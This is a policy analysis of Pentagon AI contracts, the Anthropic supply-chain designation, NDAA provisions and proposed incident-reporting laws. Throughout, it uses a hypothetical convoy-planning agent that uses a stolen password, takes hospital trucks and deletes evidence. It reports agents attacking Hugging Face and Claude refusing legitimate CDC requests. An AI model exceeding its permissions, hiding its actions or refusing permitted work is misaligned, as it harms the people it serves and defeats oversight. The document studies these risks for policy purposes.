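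The Pentagon maintained that the ruling hadn't changed much. On September 10, Michael correctly told a defense conference that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk because the second designation stood. He told reporters the same day that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

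The D.C. Circuit then upheld the second designation, which was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority held that the act doesn't require bad intent and asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and on the Pentagon's fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought that this law, too, requires malicious intent.

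The agency was evidently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to Lin's order, it used the commercial version of Claude in 2025, and Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked to fix the problem. The episode shows that refusals designed for the public can get in the way of legitimate government work. It provides little evidence of how often Claude Gov would refuse an officer, because Claude Gov is a different model with different safeguards.

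The majority's reasoning extended beyond refusals. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority concluded Claude's training could itself constrain military operations, even if Anthropic couldn't interfere with the model after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court also pointed to future updates. The reasoning could apply to any frontier developer, since all of them train their models and release new versions. It lets a defense secretary treat the effects of safety training as a security risk, though it doesn't make such training unlawful or require the Pentagon to exclude anyone. Training a model to refuse is also hard to separate from training it to be aligned.

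Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on October 13, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court doesn't seem to have decided yet.

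The litigation may already have made developers more cautious about what they tell the Pentagon. The 2025 contracts asked four of them to forecast the risks of their own products. If Lin is right about the motive, one of the four was then severely penalized after saying publicly that its model wasn't ready for certain uses. In November, a brief supporting the Pentagon cited Anthropic's statements about the dangers of frontier AI as a reason to deny it a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). A company lawyer who reads that brief might well advise engineers to describe risks more mildly in their next forecast.

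### OpenAI's terms and the May agreements

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day of Hegseth's deadline. It announced three "red lines". The military may not use its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scoring. OpenAI also said its models would run only in the cloud and the company would keep control of its safety measures.

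The first two red lines sound like Anthropic's limits, but OpenAI accepted the any-lawful-use term. The contract language it published restricts autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. If the Pentagon relaxes Directive 3000.09, the restriction may weaken too. The Intercept concludes that the deal allows any use the government considers legal. OpenAI's red lines may still be useful as a public commitment, because an obvious breach would embarrass both sides, but they don't give OpenAI the independent limits that Anthropic wanted.

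Cloud-only deployment is a technical restriction, so it depends less on the Pentagon's reading of the law. It rules out some autonomous weapons, because a model that runs in a data center can't guide a drone that has lost its data link. But the model could still command a swarm that stays connected, as in the example of the officer who orders drones to destroy the armored vehicles in a valley.

Control of the safety measures could matter most. If OpenAI runs a filter on the military's requests, it can block a request in the middle of an operation, which Anthropic never could. It's odd that the Pentagon would accept this from OpenAI after calling a weaker form of control by Anthropic an unacceptable risk. Perhaps it trusts OpenAI more, or perhaps the filters block very little. The government redacted the contract's section on system oversight, so outsiders can't tell. Amodei called the arrangement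 "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He was competing with OpenAI and had just lost a customer, but he also knew what the Pentagon had been asking for.

The terms of the Pentagon's May agreements with eight companies are much harder to compare. OpenAI said in February that it had asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company, but no public contract shows whether the other companies got those terms. Hegseth's January order covers any contract for AI services, so the May agreements probably contain the any-lawful-use term. It's unknown whether the companies negotiated red lines, run their own filters or supply versions of their models that refuse fewer requests.

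| Safeguard | Anthropic's proposal | OpenAI's published terms | May 2026 agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | Refused, because of two limits | Accepted | Probably accepted |
| Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Separate from existing law | Tied largely to existing law and policy | Unknown |
| Developer's control after deployment | None | Cloud-only, with OpenAI's own safety measures | Unknown |

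Michael defends using several suppliers on grounds unrelated to Anthropic. He told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake because any developer can fall behind. His reasoning is sensible, but having several suppliers weakens refusals, since an officer refused by one model can put the same request to another. The most permissive model on the network therefore largely determines what the military can get done.

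### The document on "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon also seems to have asked OpenAI to change how its models behave. The disputed version of amendment P00003, which The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit, defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". Unlike the any-lawful-use term, this wording covers how the model responds to requests.

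Both parties deny that the phrase is in force. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'" and that the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". His statement is narrower because it doesn't cover contract versions that are no longer active.

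The denials are hard to check, because the government's lawyer had vouched for the document as the signed version and backed away only after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to Michael, said "stray voltage or wires crossing" might explain the confusion. He promised a full account of how the document got through several official checks, then stopped replying. Publishing the signed text, which both parties must have, would settle the matter. For now, OpenAI's account is plausible but unproven, and even if it is true, the Pentagon proposed the phrase.

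Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist, thinks "minimal refusal" probably means a model with few or no safeguards. It could also just mean a model that refuses fewer lawful military requests, which the military has good reason to want. When The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help prioritize airstrikes, it refused. That is appropriate for a product open to the public, but it would not help an officer planning a lawful strike.

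The phrase wrongly treats all refusals as equally bad. Suppose planners send the convoy-planning agent 1,000 requests, of which 980 are legitimate and 20 exceed the planners' authority, such as an order to take trucks reserved for a hospital. The developer can retrain the agent in two ways.

| Version | Legitimate requests refused | Unauthorized requests refused | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
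| Original agent | 49 of 980 | 18 of 20 | 6.7% |
| Retrained to tell the two apart | 5 of 980 | 18 of 20 | 2.3% |
| Retrained to comply with nearly everything | 5 of 980 | 0 of 20 | 0.5% |

The second version is the best for the Army, but a developer paid to minimize refusals would deliver the third, which has the lowest refusal rate. A buyer who wanted the second would have to set separate refusal targets for legitimate and unauthorized requests, and give the developer examples of both. The public parts of the disputed document don't specify which requests the models should stop refusing.

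Fewer refusals also don't always mean worse alignment. One agent could obey every lawful order and still stay within its permissions when nobody is watching, while another could refuse dozens of harmless requests and still take the hospital's trucks without permission. But training a model to refuse less changes the model, so testers would have to recheck the alignment of the version the military gets.

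### Adding and removing safeguards by contract

The January memorandum shows how easily the Pentagon can present the same AI clause to every supplier. Hegseth used this power to remove limits, but a similar order could add a safeguard, such as a duty to report every time a model exceeds its permissions. An any-lawful-use term wouldn't prevent this. The Army could be free to use the convoy-planning agent for any lawful purpose and still require proof that it leaves other units' trucks alone.

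A customer's promise about how it will use a model is weak if the developer can't check whether the customer keeps it. Anthropic lost a great deal by defending two such promises, although it had no way to detect a breach on a classified network. The promises would still have had some effect, because military lawyers take contract terms seriously and a whistleblower could have cited them. They would have been much stronger if an independent office could have inspected the usage logs.

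Software controls are harder to evade than contract terms, but outsiders have more trouble judging them. OpenAI's own filters might block misuse that a contract clause would only prohibit. However, a later amendment could loosen the filters or give the Pentagon control of them, and the public might learn of the change only through another lawsuit.

Neither side is known to have proposed terms that would have done much to require alignment work. Anthropic's offer of joint research on reliability came closest. The two sides could have tied that research to the limit on autonomous weapons, so that the limit ended once a model passed agreed tests. Anthropic would then have had a commercial reason to do the research, and the Pentagon a way to get the limit lifted. They would still have had to agree on who judged the results, and the Pentagon would almost certainly have insisted on judging them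 itself.

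## Which laws and contract clauses could require safety work?

A term that the Pentagon negotiates with one developer can be removed in the next contract amendment. Laws and standard clauses last longer, and they apply to every supplier in the same position. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to write security rules for companies that supply it with AI, and the Pentagon has issued contract language on the political neutrality of language models. Two senators want large AI suppliers to report dangerous behavior by their models. These measures deal mainly with spies, hackers and bias, but some could also include alignment requirements.

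### Security rules for AI suppliers

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, requires the defense secretary to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI that the Pentagon acquires. The secretary must also amend the defense procurement rules (DFARS), "or take other similar action", to make suppliers follow the framework. The text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

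The duty would apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the Pentagon under a "contract or other agreement", which includes other transaction agreements. But if the secretary only amended the DFARS, the new rules would not cover other transaction agreements like the four awarded in 2025 unless officials wrote the rules into them. The secretary could close this gap through "other similar action", such as an order to put the same duties into every AI agreement.

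The section 1513 framework must cover theft, tampering, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), continuous monitoring and incident reports. Suppliers of the most capable models would face the strictest rules, which would require protection similar to that of the government's national security systems. The material they must protect includes a model's weights, its training data and the software for evaluating its trustworthiness. A developer would therefore have to protect its safety tests from theft, but section 1513 wouldn't require it to run safety tests.

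Good security can still catch some misaligned behavior. If security staff got an alert whenever someone used the dispatcher's password at night, they would catch the convoy-planning agent on the first of its nine nights, even if they knew nothing about alignment. The rules on data poisoning could go further, because a method that finds hidden behavior planted by an enemy might also find behavior that a model picked up by itself. But a developer could satisfy a poisoning rule by controlling who may edit the training files, without ever examining the model.

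The secretary must weigh these benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. In *The NDAA* (2026), Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold expect the Pentagon to favor speed, and they quote Hegseth's claim in his January strategy memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". However, in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026), Kraus identifies cybersecurity as an area where Congress and the Pentagon seem to agree. Section 1513 therefore has better prospects than a rule about alignment would.

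Congress set no deadline for the framework. The law required only a status update to Congress by June 16, 2026, and no framework seems to have become public since. The law also set no special penalty for suppliers that ignore the framework, so the Pentagon would have to rely on its usual remedies for breach of contract. Congress wants the Pentagon to build on existing programs such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which assesses how well contractors protect data. That program began with the NDAA for fiscal 2020 and became final only in autumn 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *CMMC For AI?*, 2026).

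A companion provision, section 1512, requires the Pentagon to adopt a department-wide AI security policy that covers jailbreaks and other threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. Section 1512 could make the military a more careful user, but it doesn't require developers to change how they train a model.

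### A team to assess models and a committee to plan ahead

Section 1533 of the same law orders the Pentagon to assess the AI models it uses. It creates a team under the head of CDAO, with members from the military services, the combatant commands and the offices that buy technology. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the Pentagon had to form the team by June 1, 2026, and the team must finish a standard assessment framework by June 1, 2027. The Pentagon then has until January 1, 2028 to assess every "major" AI system.

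The framework must include test procedures, performance standards, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. It must also require documentation of how developers built their models. This requirement is the most likely to affect frontier developers, because only they have most of that information and the Pentagon would need contract terms to get it. Under the law, the team can decide whether to ask for records of unauthorized behavior during training, which would provide some of the alignment evidence that current military tests lack.

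A system counts as major if it meets three conditions. At least 500 people in the department must use it each year. It must be part of, or materially affect, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. And it must support military operations or the department's other work, which excludes systems still in research or testing.

GenAI.mil, with 1.5 million users, easily passes the user threshold, but a model that 40 analysts use to choose bombing targets does not, however serious its mistakes. Basumallik and colleagues object that this could exempt some of the most powerful systems in the most consequential uses. The threshold keeps the workload manageable, but the number of users is a poor measure of danger. The law sets only a minimum, so the Pentagon could add high-risk systems with few users without waiting for Congress.

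Basumallik and colleagues also think the schedule is too slow, because developers release new frontier models many times a year. The military may have stopped using a model by the time the team assesses it. Section 1533 also doesn't require anyone to withdraw a model that does badly. Kraus warns that the assessments may focus less on safety than the law's wording suggests, given the Pentagon's willingness to take risks.

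Section 1535 creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the committee must develop a policy for evaluating and adopting AI more advanced than any that exists today, and for reducing its risks. That includes artificial general intelligence, a term the law doesn't define but that usually means AI that can do most human intellectual work. The committee must also assess "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence", which is about as close as the law comes to addressing loss of control of a model.

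The Pentagon was due to set up the committee by April 1, 2026. Senator Jim Banks asked in March for a briefing on its plans. By the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the committee existed, though the Pentagon had no duty to announce it. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and may meet only three or four times before its report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027. It can't impose anything on a developer, but the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report, and senior officers could use the report to recommend contract terms.

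### The "unbiased AI" clause

The Pentagon already has contract language about how a model should behave, although it concerns political bias. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The White House budget office (OMB) turned the order into instructions for federal buyers in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The Department of Energy (2026) told its buyers in May 2026 to put the principles into all new solicitations and orders for large language models. The Pentagon followed in October, about seven months after OMB's deadline for agencies to update their procurement policies.

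MeriTalk describes the two principles in the Pentagon's guidance. "Truth-seeking" means a model should put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it should not manipulate its answers to favor an ideological position. John Tenaglia, who oversees Pentagon contracting policy, wrote that compliance with the order and OMB's memorandum is mandatory.

Suppliers may have to provide model documentation, an acceptable use policy, resources for users and a way to report answers that seem to violate the principles. For riskier uses, officials may also ask about training, evaluations, content moderation and safeguards. The guidance also covers subcontractors.

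If an answer appears to break the rules, the government can notify the supplier in writing, and the supplier has 15 business days to respond. The guidance treats the principles as material terms, meaning that a violation can justify serious remedies. A supplier that refuses to correct a violation could lose the contract. But program offices may adapt the model clauses, including those on documentation and enforcement, to the complexity and risk of each purchase.

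The guidance sets no department-wide deadline of its own. OMB's memorandum also applies to existing contracts. Agencies must modify these where practicable before using an option to extend them (McCarter & English, 2026). It is unclear from public accounts whether the Pentagon's new clauses must also go into other transaction agreements, such as the 2025 awards.

### Could the same clause cover alignment?

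The guidance may already cover part of the convoy-planning agent's misbehavior. If the agent told planners that the hospital's trucks were free when it knew they were reserved, the Army could complain under "truth-seeking" because the answer was false. The Army would have no complaint if the agent took the trucks and told everyone the truth about it, because the principles cover what a model tells people and not actions such as using a password.

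The Pentagon could add a third principle, such as requiring a model to stay within the permissions its users have given it. A planner who found the stolen password in the logs would report it, a contracting officer would send the developer a notice, and the developer would have to explain and correct the problem. Trump's June memorandum NSPM-11, which calls for "steerable" and "controllable" military AI, could provide the authority, much as his earlier order did for neutrality.

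The Pentagon has put "ideological neutrality" into contract language, though the term is at least as vague as "alignment", so vagueness need not keep alignment out of contracts. Reasonable people can disagree about whether an answer on immigration is neutral. A rule about an agent's permissions would be much easier to apply, because logs can show whether the agent used, for example, a dispatcher's password.

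A better objection is that officials could abuse a vague clause. A judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and a broad duty to supply "aligned" models would give a future defense secretary another way to punish a company. That is a reason to write the clause narrowly, around specific actions such as using someone else's credentials or disabling a log.

The complaint process would suit alignment less well. It depends on users noticing a problem, and no user will notice if the agent behaves perfectly in exercises and hides what it does afterwards. Three weeks may be reasonable for correcting a biased history lesson, but if an agent were stealing trucks, the Army would need to stop it that night. A developer might also correct the agent too narrowly, training it not to use that particular password but leaving its tendency to exceed its permissions. The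 documentation provisions could help more, because officials can use them to ask for evaluations before relying on a model.

### Reports of dangerous behavior

On October 8, Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, described a bill by Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. They call it the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. It would give the defense secretary 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions. Those companies would have to tell the Pentagon about:

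- their security practices, and who has access to the model's weights and training
- suspected incidents, including unauthorized access, theft and sabotage
- past cases in which a model evaded safeguards, acted autonomously without being prompted, or behaved in other "concerning" ways

The company would have to report new national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering them. It would have to report worrying behavior and serious vulnerabilities within seven days of discovering that they were material. It would also have to certify at least once every 90 days that its information was still accurate and complete.

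The reports on behavior matter most for alignment. Suppose the developer of the convoy-planning agent saw a new version use a stolen password during an internal trial. Under the bill, the developer would have to report the incident if it was material, even if no soldier had used the new version. The 2025 contracts asked for risk forecasts but seem to have let the companies choose which risks to cover.

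OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers in the July break-in at Hugging Face on July 20. If it had recognized the behavior as material that day, the seven-day limit would have run out on July 27, more than two weeks after the attack began. A company that took longer to decide whether an incident was material would have a later deadline.

The bill may not cover OpenAI, depending on how its final text measures a deal's value. All four companies with 2025 awards would be covered if the bill counted the $200 million ceilings, but none would be covered on those awards alone if it counted only the money obligated at signing. Companies could also stay under a dollar threshold by splitting their work into smaller agreements. A rule based on the model's capability, or on how the military uses it, would be harder to avoid.

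The bill also gives developers an incentive not to test thoroughly, since the more they look for evaded safeguards, the more faults they will have to report to their customer. The 90-day certification reduces this problem only slightly, because a company that hasn't looked can truthfully certify that it knows of nothing. To encourage thorough testing, the Pentagon would have to require a minimum amount of it and avoid punishing companies merely for what they find.

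Vincent mentions no penalty for late or missing reports. A false certification would be riskier for a company, since the criminal law on false claims applies even under an other transaction agreement. Of the two sponsors, Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI without "commonsense guardrails", while Banks talked about insiders and foreign theft. If Congress trims the bill to its security provisions, it could cut the reports on model behavior first.

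### A stricter Senate bill and two gentler House proposals

Gillibrand alone had introduced a much broader bill in June, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). It covers any company that provides the Pentagon with a model the defense secretary designates as frontier AI, with no dollar threshold. Its list of incidents includes attempts by a model to copy out its own weights, "deceptive behavior" and "unauthorized autonomous action". Alignment researchers try to detect these behaviors, and the bill describes them more precisely than any enacted defense law does.

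The bill would also set conditions for the Pentagon's riskiest uses of AI. Before deployment, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had completed realistic tests and a legal review, and had arrangements for logs, shutdown procedures, fallback plans and continuous monitoring. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice. The uses that must meet these conditions include support for lethal targeting and cyber operations that affect outside networks, so the bill would cover both the target-ranking model and the hacking agent, which can fall outside Directive 3000.09. The bill's definitions mention "mission-critical logistics" as a possible high-risk use but don't require its inclusion, so the secretary would have to decide whether to include the convoy-planning agent.

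The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and has not become law. Its main weakness is that the Pentagon would largely be checking itself. An under secretary who wanted the system could approve its deployment, as under the directive. But the required logs would let Congress or an inspector check the decision afterwards.

In the House, Ronny Jackson of Texas proposed guidance instead of duties. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have the Pentagon advise AI contractors on vetting staff, controlling access and detecting espionage. The first guidance would be due after 180 days and a report to Congress by July 2028. The amendment expressly makes all of the advice optional. Voluntary guidance is quick to revise and gives developers less reason to avoid defense work, but a company under pressure to release its next model can ignore it. The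 amendment also doesn't address how models behave. It's unclear whether the House adopted it.

In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act in response to the Hugging Face attack. The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for organizations that use AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*. The standards would cover inventories of agents, checks on what agents do, and logs that nobody can alter. They would be voluntary for most organizations, but the bill would press federal contractors bidding for new work to meet them.

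Tamper-proof logs would be very useful for monitoring the convoy-planning agent, which might otherwise delete the evidence that it had taken the trucks. The standards would help an organization detect such behavior but would not require the developer to find out why it happened or train the agent not to do it. Pressure on bidders could still have some effect, because it comes before the contract is awarded, when a company has the most to gain by complying.

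### The defense law for fiscal 2027

Congress could pass some of these ideas within weeks as part of the next defense law. The House has passed its version. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives the vote as 219 to 206, not 216 to 212. The Senate's version stalled on July 14, when a vote to begin debating it failed, 50 to 46.

The House bill contains two AI programs with competing aims. One would identify, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, including those that appear during development and testing. The other is a "rapid deployment framework" to speed up the approval and use of new models, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The two could work together if an incident with one version automatically delayed the next. If they stay separate, the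 Pentagon could record a model's faults while rushing to deploy its successor.

The incident program is similar to the repository that the Senate committee wants. MeriTalk describes the incident program as internal to the department, so it would not necessarily require developers to disclose problems in their own laboratories. Banks says he has worked on language for the defense law that would require AI companies with government contracts to report possible insider threats, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. Reporting disloyal employees would do little for alignment unless companies also had to report on their models.

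Another House provision, section 803, could make new safety clauses harder to apply. It would limit the use of certain procurement clauses for commercial products, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), and frontier models often count as commercial products. Cutting clauses makes it easier for ordinary companies to sell to the Pentagon, but Congress might have to exempt an alignment clause by name.

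On December 4, Eastland wrote in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators expected to release the final text within days. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills restricting exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, none of which deals with what the Pentagon buys. It was not yet clear which AI safety provisions had survived the negotiations.

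Proposals left out of this year's law may have better prospects in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a general AI bill to expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Such a law could apply to developers whether or not they sell to the military, which would make a separate reporting duty for defense contractors less important.

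### An alignment promise outside any contract

The clearest commitment to alignment work is in a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed on deadlines on December 3. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that "monitor the alignment of models". The controls are partly meant to stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", much like what the convoy-planning agent did.

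Breaking the accord carries no legal penalty, and a company could satisfy much of it with weak controls. But four of the signers also made agreements in May to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon could copy the accord's promise into those contracts and ask for the auditor's findings as a deliverable. The companies would find it awkward to reject a duty they had already accepted in public, although they might well resist making it enforceable.

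The table sorts the measures by the duties they place, or would place, on developers.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Security | Reporting | Behavior | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 | Law, with no public framework yet | Protect models, weights and data | Security incidents | — | — |
| Section 1533 | Law, with a framework due in June 2027 | Depends on the framework | Documentation, if contracts require it | Depends on the framework | — |
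| Section 1535 | Law, with a report due in January 2027 | — | — | — | — |
| "Unbiased AI" guidance | Issued in October 2026 | — | Documentation and answers to notices | Truth-seeking and neutrality | — |
| Banks-Gillibrand bill | Proposed | Voluntary guidance | Incidents, evaded safeguards and unprompted actions | — | — |
| Gillibrand's June bill | Proposed | — | Incidents, including deceptive behavior | — | — |
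| Jackson amendment | Proposed, adoption unclear | Voluntary guidance | — | — | — |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Proposed | Standards for agents, pressed on bidders | Tamper-proof logs | — | — |
| House incident program | Awaiting the final defense law | — | Mainly within the Pentagon | — | — |
| White House accord | Voluntary | — | External audit | Monitor alignment | — |

NSPM-11 directs federal agencies to prioritize research on steerable and controllable AI, but none of these measures requires developers to do such research or provides money for it.

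## Does the Pentagon have enough bargaining power to change how AI developers work?

These requirements would matter only to developers that want to keep selling to the Pentagon. The contracts are tiny compared with what frontier developers earn elsewhere, and Anthropic showed in February that a developer can turn down a condition and keep growing. The government can apply more pressure in other ways, but most of those powers belong to the White House and the Commerce Department. Still, since the 1980s the Pentagon has sometimes gotten companies to change their commercial software, mostly when other customers wanted the same thing.

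### How small the contracts are

A $200 million ceiling over two years comes to $100 million a year. That was about 0.5% of OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025, and the share has fallen since. (Annualized revenue projects a recent period over a full year.)

| Measure of revenue | Yearly amount | $100 million as a share |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI, annualized, end of 2025 | $20 billion | 0.5% |
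| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026, times four | $40 billion | 0.25% |
| OpenAI, annualized, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | 0.2% |
| OpenAI, unnamed sources, September 2026 | nearly $70 billion | 0.14% |
| Anthropic, 12 months to September 2026 | $35 billion | 0.29% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026, times four | $68 billion | 0.15% |

The figures for OpenAI conflict. Axios reported the $70 billion in September, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) puts annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. The lower figure fits better with the $10 billion OpenAI took in from July to September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The two companies have also counted revenue differently, so the table does not reliably show which is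 bigger.

All of these shares are based on CDAO paying the whole ceiling, but at signing it committed just under $2 million to each company. OpenAI takes in that much in about 26 minutes at its third-quarter pace.

Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts revenue for the past 12 months at $35 billion, so all agencies together would account for less than $350 million.

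Later orders don't seem to have changed this, although the sums in the May agreements for classified networks aren't public. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* found that the Pentagon had earmarked more than $5.8 billion in the last fiscal year for nine AI companies, some of which aren't frontier developers. To provide a tenth of OpenAI's revenue, the Pentagon would have to pay the company about $4 billion a year, or nearly 70% of that total.

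The Pentagon has far more power over companies that specialize in defense. Palantir, which makes data and targeting software, reported $809 million in US government revenue for one quarter of 2026, according to Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026). A fully paid 2025 award would bring a frontier developer $25 million a quarter. Even for defense specialists, though, contract ceilings are higher than actual orders. Anduril's president said of his company's $20 billion Army agreement, "There's no money attached to it, this is just a contract vehicle." The orders are still substantial, such as $192 million in August for the first eight production units of a targeting system, which Palantir and Anduril share.

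This suggests the Pentagon could put pressure on developers indirectly, through a contractor. Palantir runs the military's Maven targeting system, for which Anthropic supplied the language model during the war with Iran, as Poulson noted. The Pentagon could make Palantir log everything a model does inside Maven, and Palantir could hardly refuse. But Palantir doesn't train the model, so it could only pass on a demand about training to a developer that needs the business much less than Palantir does.

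xAI may be the exception among the four developers. It is now part of SpaceX, whose own listing documents called good relations with US government agencies critical to its business. A threat to SpaceX's launch contracts would worry xAI's owners more than the loss of a $200 million AI award.

### What a demand costs the developer

Revenue shares are only a rough guide to bargaining power. A developer has a financial reason to accept a demand if *P* + *V* > *C*, where *P* is the profit from the contract, *V* is the value of everything else the customer can give or withhold, and *C* is the cost of meeting the demand.

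If the Army does pay $100 million a year for the convoy-planning agent and the developer keeps 11% of that (Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter), *P* is $11 million. It could be higher, because the developer has already paid to train the underlying model.

For $11 million a year, the developer would readily share safety tests it has already run, and might assign a few researchers to find out why the agent exceeds its permissions. It would be much less willing to delay its next flagship model. OpenAI takes in about $770 million a week, so a delay that reduced one week's revenue by 5% would cost it about $38 million. The Pentagon's money can therefore buy information and extra work on a military version, but a demand that slows the main product requires a large *V*.

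### Classified work and a good name

Only the government can offer classified work. It controls the networks, the security clearances and the benchmarks built from real operations, and a developer that loses access to them can't buy a substitute. But much of what a developer learns from classified work must stay classified. It can't train its public model on secret supply records, for example, so the commercial benefit is mostly experience with difficult customers.

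A Pentagon contract may also reassure banks, hospitals and foreign governments. Developers want government customers for more than the immediate revenue, since Anthropic offered Claude to federal agencies for $1 per user. That offer was due to expire on October 31, 2026, and Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) describes its replacement, a 40% discount with no minimum spending.

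The same deal suggests that the Pentagon's disapproval does limited damage. Anthropic said in October that about 500 federal, state and local organizations used Claude, and that weekly users of its government version had grown about eightfold since February, the month of Trump's order to stop using Claude. Nobody has independently verified these numbers. Judge Lin's injunction also helped Anthropic by suspending that order from late March, so the figures don't show how much damage an unrestrained government could have done.

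### Threats

The supply-chain-risk designation is the harshest measure the Pentagon has used against a frontier developer. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned of "material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the designation and Trump's order. Companies have to list such risks, so the warning is weak evidence of how large they are. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, some 47% more than in the second quarter, and its listing in November raised $81 billion. The company might have grown faster without the dispute, but the designation didn't visibly hold it back.

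The designation also hurt the Pentagon, which took months to replace a model it was using in a war. A threat to stop buying from a developer is credible only if the military can manage without that developer's products.

In June the Commerce Department affected Anthropic's business far more in a single step, by putting worldwide export restrictions on two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers to be sure of complying, and the department later lifted the restrictions. The cloud computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that such interventions have a "chilling effect" on research, and that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model. Such caution could lead a developer to test more carefully, or just to spend more time on its relations with officials.

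*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Control over a model's release affects most of a developer's revenue, while a Pentagon contract affects a fraction of 1%. The Pentagon can benefit from this power only when the White House or the Commerce Department shares its aims.

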